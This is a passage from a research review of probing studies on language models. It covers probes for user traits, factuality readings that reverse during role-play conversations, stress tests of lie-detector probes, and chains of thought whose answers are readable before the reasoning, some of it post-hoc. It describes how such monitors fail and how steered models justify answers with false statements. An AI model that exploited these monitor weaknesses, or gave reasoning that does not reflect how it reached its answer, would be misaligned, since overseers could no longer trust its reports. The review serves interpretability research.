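Garg's result doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a model of its user, and Garg concludes that the published accuracies don't show whether it has one. The conversations were meant to reveal the trait, so a program that searched for "my mom" would score about 97%, as would a network that understood it was talking to a child.

Training a probe on one model's existing conversations and testing it on the other's would be a harder test. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Garg attributes part of the drop to the classifier having learned GPT-3.5's style. This fits age and socioeconomic status, where classifiers trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored 93% and 97%, but not gender, where such a classifier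 scored only 77%. Llama-2-Chat's pretend users may have revealed less about their gender. Either way, a probe could beat the text classifier by up to 24 points on gender, which is enough to show whether it uses information beyond the words.

A better solution is to train the probe on one kind of clue and test it on another that doesn't contain the words that reveal the trait in the first. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on messages in which users stated their traits. Each message also mentioned someone who differed from the user, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich," so a probe that merely detected the word "rich" would make mistakes. They then tested the probes on messages that gave only the user's name.

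In Magistral, a model with 24 billion weights, the probe scored 0.989 at telling women's first names from men's. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen woman's name as more female than a randomly chosen man's, so guessing would give 0.5. A classifier trained only on words like "woman" and "man" would have no basis for sorting Rebecca from Gregory, so the network must have learned the connection in training. Occupations gave similar results. In Qwen3 14B, the probe's reading of a user's gender from their job had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share of women in that job in US labour statistics. Steering the models along the race direction also shifted their predictions of whether a user's parents came from Nigeria or France.

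These results are much better evidence of a user model than the original accuracies, but a name might still activate a general "female" direction that isn't tied to the user. A message such as "I'm Rebecca and my neighbour is Gregory" would test this, since only a reading tied to the user should be unaffected by Gregory's name.

### How the reading changes over later rounds

A user model should also last through a conversation, since someone who mentions being 16 at the start is still 16 six messages later. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025). They criticized the data of Chen and colleagues for conveying traits mostly through stereotypes, and built 14,000 conversations from templates to vary facts and stereotypes separately. Each conversation opened with an introduction that either stated a trait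 or gave no information. Six rounds of small talk followed, about either neutral items such as bread or stereotyped ones such as miso soup, which the study associates with Asian users.

The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, each followed by the sentence that Chen and colleagues had appended. To test them, they added that sentence after the introduction and again after one, three and six more rounds, removing it each time before the conversation continued. When the user had stated a trait and the small talk was neutral, the probes' accuracy varied by model. On Llama, it stayed above 90% throughout. On Gemma, it dropped in the first round for most traits and then steadied or partly recovered. On OLMo, it fell sharply, to 67% for age by the end.

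Another measurement suggests that OLMo kept track of the user's age even though its probe score fell. The researchers also checked which age group each model rated most likely to complete the appended sentence. After six rounds, the user's real age group still came first in about 90% of conversations, in OLMo as well as the other two. Much of the fall in OLMo's probe score therefore looks like a false negative. The probe was trained only on introductions, and the network may represent the same information differently after six rounds of talk about food and hobbies. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the probe could also answer "no information", which wasn't an option in the other measurement. In neutral conversations, where the user had revealed nothing, the probes on Llama and Gemma tended to drift towards "child". Probes for other properties can be unstable too, and *Linear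 representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes readings that reverse during role-play.

Stereotypes had a large effect when the user hadn't stated a trait. By the end of conversations about stereotypically Asian items, the probe labelled Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Llama the figures were 24.6% and zero. Items such as miso soup weren't in the probes' training data, so the words themselves can't explain this. Asking the models directly would have missed the effect, since they named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to questions such as "What is my race?" Indirect requests sometimes revealed it. After one Asian-themed conversation, Llama wrote a story about the user at a festival of their own culture, with Korean street food and K-pop.

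More surprisingly, small talk could override what users had said about themselves. When white users discussed items associated with another race, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. Probes on Llama gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time when the conversation fitted another gender's stereotypes. A lasting record of the user should not change when the user mentions an interest such as designing clothes, so these readings seem to be partly a record of the user and partly an impression of the recent conversation.

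### Real users reveal less

Pretend users and templates provide unusually clear clues. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used tens of thousands of conversations between real people and chatbots, and the traits those people reported. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B at the last token. In the later layers, nearly all the probes beat random guessing and always choosing the most common group, but not by much. They were scored by macro F1, which weighs a probe's false alarms against its misses and counts every group equally. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 for the full range of groups, and around 70 when a probe chose between two equally common ones, where guessing would give about 50.

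Context gating could explain the low scores, since a user who wants travel tips gives the model little reason to work out their religion. But the conversations may also have contained too little information, which Garg shows is easy to mistake for a failure of the network. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several scientific studies, which required them to infer how much the studies truly differed. On noisier data, a probe's score for this hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, while the floor stayed at zero. The probe recovered 84% of the headroom before and 85% after, so the networks were using the less informative data just as well.

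The real conversations may also have too little headroom, though because of a low ceiling rather than the high floor of the role-played ones. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, to state the users' traits, which is about as direct a way to evoke this knowledge as a prompt can be. Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. For age, it was right 50.5% of the time, when always guessing the most common age group would have been right 52.8% of the time. Kimi gave common answers too often, so its accuracy isn't a true ceiling, but the result suggests that the users had revealed little about themselves.

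The little that the probes did find could come from the conversation's topic. Younger users talk about job searches more often, for example, and a classifier that counted words could use that. Topic also affected the models' advice more than the user's traits did. When two people had discussed different topics, Gemma's salary recommendations to them differed by $1,677 on average if they belonged to the same demographic group and $1,681 if they didn't. When they had discussed the same topic, the differences were $1,483 and $1,508.

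### A human or an AI

The traits discussed so far are hard to vary without also changing what the user writes. An experimenter can instead keep the partner the same and change only what the model is told about it. *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, Metzgar's 2026 slides on unfinished doctoral work, describes an experiment that did this with pairs of Llama-2-Chat models. Metzgar told one model in each pair, the participant, in a prompt that its partner was, for example, "Gregory (a human)" or "ChatGPT (an AI)", but the partner was always another copy of Llama-2-Chat. Fifty participants each discussed 40 topics, giving 2,000 conversations of five turns each.

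Metzgar then used probes to predict, from the participant's activations just before it responded, which label it had been given. The probes might have succeeded merely by detecting the words "a human" or "an AI" in the prompt, so Metzgar ran another 2,000 conversations as a control. In these, the prompt gave one of the two phrases as the participant's code word for the session, unrelated to its partner.

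| | Label describes the partner | Label is a code word |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best layer | 79.5% | 55.0% |
| Average accuracy over all layers | 73.6% | 51.7% |
| Layers where the probe beat chance | 41 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Measures of conversation that differed between labels | 17 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

An accuracy of 55.0% on 400 test conversations is two standard errors above chance, which is unremarkable for the best of 41 layers. So the probe could decode the label when the label described the partner, but essentially failed when the label was a code word.

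A linear probe can't find the code word when the model is about to discuss something else, even though the word is in the prompt and the model could presumably repeat it if asked. This looks like a very simple case of context-gated knowledge. A researcher could check this by asking the model for the code word and running the probe again.

### Identity or style

The success is harder to interpret because the label also changed the conversations (last row of the table). When the partner was labeled human, participants asked more questions, referred more to mental states, and used more fillers and the casual "like". When the partner was labeled AI, they were more polite and positive. *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners*, a companion study, also found that labels changed GPT-3.5-turbo's style across 2,000 conversations, though not on all the same measures.

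When the participant writes a later response, its input includes its own earlier replies. A probe could therefore give the right answer by detecting that the conversation is casual, even if the network no longer represented who the partner was supposed to be. The partner may add to the effect by adopting the participant's tone. In *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, Gemma-2-27B took on the personality of simulated users without being told to.

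Style is also easy to find in activations. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared requests that differed in gender-associated phrasing and in the name at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, the activations encoded the phrasing strongly, and the phrasing affected the output. A probe for the gender of the name peaked at 72%, and the name had no effect on the output. Averaging activations over the whole text probably weakened the signal from a single name, but a probe on a long conversation could still easily pick up style rather than identity.

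The code-word control can't settle this. It holds the words of the label fixed, but it also removes the differences in style, because a code word doesn't affect how the participant talks. So the text floor is probably close to 50% in the control and could be much higher in the main experiment. A classifier trained on the transcripts without the prompts would measure that floor.

Two details of the experiment add to the doubt. The main prompts included names such as Gregory and ChatGPT, which the code-word prompts didn't, so the control doesn't match all the wording. The 41 layers also include the embedding layer, where a token's activations depend only on which token it is, and the probe beat chance even there. Unless that was luck, the token at the readout position must have differed between the two kinds of conversation, so the probe could get at least part of the answer from the text alone.

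Metzgar also steered the model, using

h′ = h + N·y·w

where w is the probe's weight vector, y is +1 for "human" and −1 for "AI", and N sets the strength. Metzgar applied this at the 15 layers with the most accurate probes while the model answered 60 questions. Human steering and AI steering produced different text on 13 of 21 measures, and 11 of those differences went in the same direction as the effect of the labels. Asked how to get a neighbour to be quieter, the model gave a numbered list when steered towards "AI". When steered towards "human", it wrote a chatty reply full of "you know" and stage directions such as giggling.

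This shows that the probe's direction affects what the model writes, but a direction for casual speech would do the same. Steering also did not reproduce the differences in politeness and positive sentiment that the labels had caused. Metzgar chose the steering strength partly by counting how many measures changed, which makes a high count more likely.

A further analysis gives some support to the identity explanation. For each of ten mental concepts, such as emotions, attention and intentions, Metzgar wrote pairs of prompts about humans and AIs and computed the direction that separated the two sides. All ten directions aligned more closely with the probe's weights than a direction for biological processes or one for round and angular shapes. A direction for formality aligned no better than the one for shapes, which counts against the idea that the probe only measures how formal a conversation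 is. But the formality prompts described ways of writing, such as sending three short messages instead of one long one. They weren't written in the chatty style of the human-labelled conversations, so they may not capture the kind of casualness that the probe could have learned.

Swapping the labels on finished conversations would separate identity from style. A researcher could place every transcript once after a prompt that describes the partner as Gregory, a human, and once after a prompt that describes it as ChatGPT, an AI, then record the activations before the next reply. Each transcript would appear equally often with both labels, so style alone would predict the label with exactly 50% accuracy. Both copies of a transcript would have to stay together in either the training set or the test set. For the control, the same transcripts would follow prompts that gave "Gregory (a human)"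 or "ChatGPT (an AI)" as a code word. If the probe still scored well on the partner prompts and failed on the code words, the network would be representing who it had been told it was talking to. If it failed on both, the 79.5% probably came from style.

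## Facts and self-descriptions that reverse during a conversation

A chat model may deny being conscious at first, then claim the opposite after a long conversation about its inner life. The answers alone don't show whether the activations behind them have changed too. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated this with a probe for factual answers in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with the chat model Gemma 3 27B. On the topics of the conversations, the probe's reading reversed, so that false answers scored as factual and true ones as non-factual. If the network had stopped computing the property, the reading would have faded to nothing instead.

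### Two answers to every question

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions, then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct. They removed unclear cases by hand and balanced the questions so that "yes" is right about half the time. The generic questions cover basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions concern the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

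The researchers gave the model every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if the model had given that answer. They recorded the activations at the answer word, so they could score answers that the model would never have given. They fitted a linear probe on the generic questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. With this design, a classifier that only adds up evidence from individual words would favour the same answer, "Yes" or "No", on every question, so it would prefer the factual answer only half the time.

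To summarize the readings, they calculated a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual one. The score φ is the probe's output w·h + b before σ turns it into a probability. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other answer scores −1.5, the question adds 3.5 to the margin. If the two scores are swapped, it adds −3.5. The constant b and any shift that affects both answers equally cancel out. This was useful in the consciousness conversation, which pushed all the answers somewhat towards the non-factual side.

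### Opposite day

The researchers began with a short exchange in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the reverse of every true answer. In the scripted replies, the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and the Earth is a million times larger than the sun.

With no conversation before the question, the probe separated the two kinds of answer cleanly. The opposite-day instruction greatly reduced the separation, and the example answers then reversed it. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Both results appeared in Qwen3 14B too, with more noise.

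The probe may have been detecting the answer expected in context, since that is usually the factual one. Suppose being factual contributes α to a question's margin and being the expected answer contributes β. The margin is then α + β on an empty prompt and α − β on opposite day. If β is larger than α, the probe's output reverses even though the network's representation of the facts hasn't changed.

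Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions, with labels that always matched the facts. The probe can score well on both only if it uses a direction along which β is small. They used this more robust probe in their main experiments.

Other probes have the same weakness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models to answer in square brackets, then supplied a correct answer in parentheses and a wrong one in square brackets. On Gemma 3 27B, several existing probes for truth or lying nearly always scored the wrong answer as more truthful, and one did so every time. These probes had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, which usually coincides with truth in their training data.

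### Consciousness and chakras

The consciousness conversation comes from *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024). Shanahan held it with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, over 49 turns. He opened by suggesting that nobody would see what the model wrote if it whispered, and the model soon described sensations that might be compared to emotions. Lampinen and colleagues replayed part of this conversation to Gemma, changing the names so that Gemma appeared to have written Claude's replies. Their other conversation was a script by a Gemini model, in which the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually describes itself as a god.

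In both conversations, the sturdier probe's margin for generic questions stayed roughly where it was, while the margin for questions on the topic went from positive to negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the share that matched the factual label:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
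| Model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is the clearer of the two because Gemma's answers reversed completely and the correct answers are less open to dispute than those about whether a language model has experiences. Results were generally stable, but accuracy on the identity questions fell by more than a quarter after the conversation in which the chatbot called itself a god.

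The stability of the generic readings is also a little less impressive than it looks, because Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to probe partly by its accuracy on generic questions after these same conversations. However, other layers showed much the same pattern from the point where factuality first became readable, about a third of the way through the network.

The readings changed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own replies to Shanahan's side of the conversation, so the reversal doesn't depend on replaying another model's words. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-weight version showed little change. Larger models might adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest one might not follow long conversations well. The results for Qwen3 14B were inconclusive because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions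 correctly with no conversation, which left no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

Contrast-Consistent Search, another way of finding the direction, had the same problem. It looks for a truth-like direction without labels, by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. After the conversations, its directions often performed at or below chance on the topic questions, and many also failed on generic questions.

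### Why a reversed reading is not an absent one

A probe that finds nothing has an accuracy of about 50% and a margin of about zero. A fully reversed probe might score 10%, which is as informative as 90% because its two outputs can be swapped. The network must therefore still be computing something that distinguishes the two answers. But a researcher needs labelled examples from the same context to discover that the outputs need swapping.

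Both results can come from a change in where the network stores the distinction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied this in four models with 3 to 12 billion weights. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for a false response from those for a true one, which gives a "truth vector" v. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, then measured the angle between the two vectors:

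θ = arccos[(v_c · v_nc) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_nc‖)]

The subscripts c and nc stand for "context" and "no context", and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Now suppose that a probe fitted without context has weights w that point along v_nc. In the new context, the statement adds

w · v_c = ‖w‖ ‖v_c‖ cos θ

to the margin. This is positive when the angle is below 90° and negative when it is above. At exactly 90° it is zero, even if the true and false responses are as far apart as they ever were. The probe then gives a false negative because it is looking along the wrong direction.

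In the experiments, the two truth vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers, but they never aligned completely. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it. Adding a passage also generally increased the distance between true and false responses, so a weak reading from a probe fitted on empty prompts doesn't necessarily mean that the network has stopped distinguishing them.

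Reversals can also disappear in an average. If a probe is right 90% of the time in half of the conversations and 10% of the time in the other half, its pooled accuracy is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

The true average here is exactly at chance, so collecting more data doesn't help. It would help if neutral prompts had only diluted a good result. A single conversation can mislead in the same way, because a margin that goes from positive to negative must pass through zero.

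For someone using a probe to catch false claims, a reversal is worse than no reading, because the probe labels false claims as true with high confidence. Testing the probe on a few science questions mid-conversation wouldn't reveal the problem. In the chakras conversation, it would have passed that test and still misclassified the claims about chakras.

### A new role or a new belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the readings change because the model is playing a role that the conversation suggests. This fits a broader view of chat models that Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). On that view, a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant.

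The best evidence for the role-play interpretation is a scripted debate in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. As Gemma processed the debate, its readings moved back and forth depending on which side was speaking, which shouldn't happen if they reflected a settled belief about its own consciousness.

Content had much less effect when the text presented it as fiction. The researchers tested conversations in which a user asks for a science-fiction story and the model writes one. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the readings on that subject. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name changed them somewhat more, but far less than the other conversations did. It seems to matter that the model appears to have made the claims in its own voice, since the content alone doesn't explain the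 reversal.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) also found, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, that stating a falsehood in the prompt isn't enough to make a model believe it. They gave Qwen3-8B a false fact and had it process text that accepted the fact. When they translated the model's middle-layer activations into the words they pointed towards, words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up well above their usual level.

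If the role-play interpretation is right, the sturdier probe may detect what the current character believes. Opposite-day training can't rule this out, because someone playing that game still knows the facts and merely states the reverse, so the character's beliefs match the facts in every training example. The two differ only when the character seems to believe its own false statements, as the self-proclaimed god does.

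However, von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe that did keep the two apart, using a very similar addition to its training data. Some of their examples told the model to always answer "No", or always "Yes", where that answer was wrong. They then tested the probe on models playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, with true and false answers placed after the same character description. On Gemma 3 27B, it scored 0.900 on a scale where 1 means it always ranks the true answer higher, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal. An older probe, built from instructions to be honest or untruthful, scored 0.201 on the same test.

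Gemma 3 27B can therefore play a character while a probe can still read out what the model would normally answer. This favours role-play over a change of belief, but it doesn't explain why the output of the probe used by Lampinen and colleagues reversed. The later experiment differed in two ways that could matter: it set up each character with a short description followed by a single question, and it applied the probe at a token marking the end of the answer. Testing the newer probe on the chakras conversation would be a good way to find out whether either difference matters.

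*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports a similar result with historical figures. When told to be someone like Darwin, Llama 3.3 70B took on the identity every time. Yet a truth probe scored false beliefs from the character's era, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether, close to falsehoods the character would have rejected.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested belief without a probe. They had a model assert one of these false beliefs, then told it that many experts disagreed. Models trained on 300 in-character answers kept asserting the claim only 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised this to 62%. It also moved the probe's scores for these beliefs roughly an eighth of the way from its typical score for falsehoods to its typical score for truths. So training can produce something closer to a belief,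 while role-playing on request seems to leave the model's usual representation of the facts mostly unchanged.

Lampinen and colleagues ran a comparable test by adding one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says that the conversation has been an evaluation and asks for a review of any problematic replies, and the scripted answer criticizes the earlier claims. The topic margin moved substantially back towards the correct answers but stayed negative. Such a quick recovery suggests that the earlier change was shallow. But the script also cast the model as a critic, so the result doesn't show whether Gemma would have retracted the claims unprompted.

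Other researchers describe such changes as belief updating. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats examples in a prompt as evidence that shifts a model's beliefs about which underlying concept applies. This is compatible with role-play if the concept is the kind of character that is speaking. The network would then update its estimate of the character and represent answers from that character's point of view, without changing its own beliefs about chakras.

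Training on ordinary text could encourage these reversals. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The network learned to separate true statements from false ones because this helped it predict what came next. By the same logic, after several confident claims about chakras, a network should predict the text better if it assigns a higher probability to similar claims.

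The evidence so far favors role-play over a lasting change of belief as the explanation for the reversal. The swings during the debate are hard to explain any other way, and the weak effect of stories also points to role-play.

### Few conversations and an untested cause

Each conversation needs its own set of questions, so Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and a narrow range of concepts. They also warn that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this warning in *The Assistant Axis*. They measured how far three chat models moved from their usual assistant character, and found that conversations about AI self-awareness moved them a long way. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the models' position, so a researcher's question such as "Do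 you experience qualia?" may itself move the model.

The causal role of the reversed readings is also unknown. The researchers recorded the activations after the answer was already in the text, so those activations can't have produced it. The earlier paper *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) suggests that truth directions can have a causal role, because moving a premise along such a direction affected the reading for a conclusion that depended on it. But the paper's probes also responded to unrelated or garbled premises, which should have made no difference.

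Lampinen and colleagues ran a steering experiment with a different direction, taken from the token just before the answer. With no prior conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the questions about both topics. It had a similar effect on the consciousness questions after the consciousness conversation. But after the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more likely to answer "no" to the questions about chakras.

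## What becomes readable during written reasoning

In the conversations that reversed Gemma's readings, much of the text that caused the change was written in the model's own voice. Something similar happens within a single response when a model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so a property that no probe could find in the prompt may become readable partway through the chain.

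### Why written steps allow more computation

A language model passes every token through the same fixed stack of layers. If it computes an intermediate result at layer 40, only the layers above 40 can use that result, even when processing later tokens in the prompt. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous one can therefore run out of layers. In the lookback experiments, an 80-layer model retrieved one character's belief only at layer 56, which left 24 layers for anything that depended on it.

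Writing removes this limit. Once the model has written "the keys are on the shelf", that result enters the first layer as text, and all the layers are available for the next step. A model with L layers can perform about L sequential steps in one pass over the prompt, and up to about T × L steps if it writes a chain of T reasoning tokens.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested models on parity, the task of deciding whether a given digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The models could solve it by counting in writing, but did little better than guessing when they had to answer at once.

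What the chain contains matters more than its length. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on stories in which people move objects while others are out of the room. The questions depended on what each person believed. The researchers compared three styles of reasoning:

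| What the model wrote | Median length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every event, then the current state of objects and beliefs | 852 tokens | 86.6% |
| Every event, then only what it changed | 648 tokens | 43.8% |
| Only the sentences relevant to the question | 38 tokens | 69.4% |

As the model wrote down the full state less often, its accuracy fell until it was no better than answering directly. A written state helps because the model can continue from it without working through the whole story again.

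### What Ann thinks Ben believes

Beliefs about beliefs are a natural case for written steps. Consider this story:

1. Ann and Ben put the keys in a drawer together.
2. Ben goes out, and Ann moves the keys to a shelf.
3. Ann goes home. Ben comes back, finds the keys and puts them in his bag.

Suppose the keys are in the bag, as Ben knows, but Ann believes they are on the shelf. The last place she knows Ben saw them is the drawer, so the answer to "Where does Ann think Ben believes the keys are?" is the drawer. A helpful chain of reasoning would be: "Ann last saw the keys on the shelf. Ben was out when she moved them there from the drawer. So Ann thinks he believes they are in the drawer."

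You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, propose a way to measure how much nesting such a question really involves. For a question that names k people, let s₁ be the latest event that settles what the first person believes, s₂ the latest event that settles what the first thinks the second believes, and so on. The effective order is the number of different events in this list:

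r = |{s₁, …, s_k}|

Here event 2 determines what Ann believes and event 1 determines what she thinks Ben believes, so r = 2. If Ben instead stays and watches Ann move the keys, and the story ends there, event 2 determines both, so r = 1. The question is worded the same way, but a model can answer it correctly just by naming where the keys are.

Many published test questions have this weakness. You et al. examined 120 questions from the Hi-ToM benchmark that each name four people, and found that only three had an effective order of four. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a less deeply nested question. A probe trained on such questions could score well without reading any nested belief, so its floor should account for those simpler answers as well as the words of the story.

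You et al. wrote new questions without the shared-event shortcut and gave them to four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Without a chain of thought, average accuracy was 73.5% on questions about one person's belief, 44.6% with two people and 20.0% with four. Chains seemed to help somewhat. On four-person questions, GPT-6 Sol scored 42% with a chain and 32.5% without, although the 42% covers only stories and the 32.5% also covers dialogues. Its score rose to 76% when it only had to convert each story into a record of who saw what and an ordinary program worked out the answer. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in applying the rule to the events, which a written chain would have to do.

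### Replaying a recorded chain

To find out when a conclusion becomes readable, a researcher needs the activations from every point in the chain. The researcher can recover them, apart from small rounding differences, by running the prompt and the saved chain back through the same model. This works even though a model usually picks each new token partly at random, because the activations depend only on the weights and the text so far.

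*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used this method to read activations at several points in each chain with a single pass. A researcher replaying a chain can also cut it short and ask for an answer, or change one sentence and compare the results. The replay has to use the model that wrote the chain, because activations from another model would only show how that other model processes the text.

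If a network does some of its reasoning in vectors instead of words, replaying the text doesn't work, and a researcher would have to save the vectors too. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small network that reasons this way through a sequence of arithmetic steps. On two-step problems, the intermediate result was readable from the vectors. On problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable.

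### Answers readable before the reasoning

Several experiments have found the answer in the activations before the model writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights questions that had two possible answers. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took activations at the colon. They trained linear probes to predict which answer the model would give after reasoning. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, where a probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

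| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Probe score before chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The more written reasoning improved accuracy, the less of the answer was readable beforehand. Probe scores for logic were even lower in the other four models, between 0.69 and 0.78.

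Steering along the probe's direction often changed the final answer, and more often than steering along random directions of the same length. The model then sometimes justified its new answer with a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

The task about acceptable behaviour is the only social one here, and it concerns norms rather than people's beliefs. Its baseline accuracy may also be high, since the description of the behaviour may contain words that reveal whether it is acceptable.

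Esakkiraja and colleagues found a similar result for tool use. They gave two reasoning models requests and descriptions of software tools, then used probes to predict whether the model would call a tool. On two benchmarks, the probes scored above 0.90 just before the first token of reasoning. The score dropped early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' early predictions matched their final ones more than 80% of the time, though always guessing the more common choice would match more than half the time. Steering changed the decision in up to 79% of cases, while steering with a direction from an unrelated task never changed it. The prompts themselves may explain some of the early success, because one benchmark includes requests with no tools available.

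### Answers readable only near the end

Whether an answer is readable early seems to depend on how much work the question takes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that often take several steps. At successive points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: using a probe, cutting the chain and making the model answer at once, and asking another language model whether the text so far had settled on an answer.

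On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text revealed a choice. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together. Boppana and colleagues also measured how differently the probe's and the text reader's accuracy changed over the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

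These results depended on the type of probe. Linear probes that read activations from a single token scored near chance throughout. The successful probes pooled activations from all the tokens so far and learned how much weight to give each one. A study using only single-token probes would have reported a false negative. Cox and colleagues succeeded with one token because they always read the same position, just before the chain, whereas the probes in this study had to work at any point in a long text.

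Xu and colleagues found a much sharper change on parity. They trained small probes on Qwen3-32B and on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to solve the test tasks. In the smaller model, the probe gave the correct final answer an average probability of 0.51 (chance is 0.5) when the model had counted all but the last digit, and 0.97 once it had counted the last digit. The result for Qwen3-32B was nearly the same.

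Until then, the network was still doing useful computation by keeping a running count, and a probe for that count would probably have succeeded at every digit. The final answer was unreadable because one more digit could still change it. Similarly, a probe partway through the chain about Ann might fail to find "drawer" but still detect whether Ben was present when she moved the keys.

Even late in a chain of thought, a probe that seems to find the model's answer may only be finding the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They took activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in chains that hadn't yet named the right one. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name, with 96.6% accuracy (baseline 23.4%). Another predicted the model's final answer,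 with only 22.1% accuracy (baseline 18.6%). Final answers could be predicted only at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote them in its conclusion, but with 85.7% accuracy one token before.

This isn't true of every task. On MMLU questions, Han and colleagues found that the final answer was easier to read from Qwen3-8B than the next candidate, which fits the early readings on recall questions. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe at once, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

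In the story about the keys, a probe for any location is likely to find "shelf" just before the model writes "Ann last saw the keys on the shelf". Researchers should therefore check whether a probe for Ann's view of Ben's belief still finds "drawer" when the next location in the text is different.

### Belief questions and the "think vector"

These probing experiments include no separate results for questions about beliefs. The closest task is MuSR, a collection of prose puzzles that is one of the 12 tasks Xu and colleagues used. Some MuSR puzzles involve working out where a character will look for an object, but Xu and colleagues treat the collection as a single test of logical reasoning.

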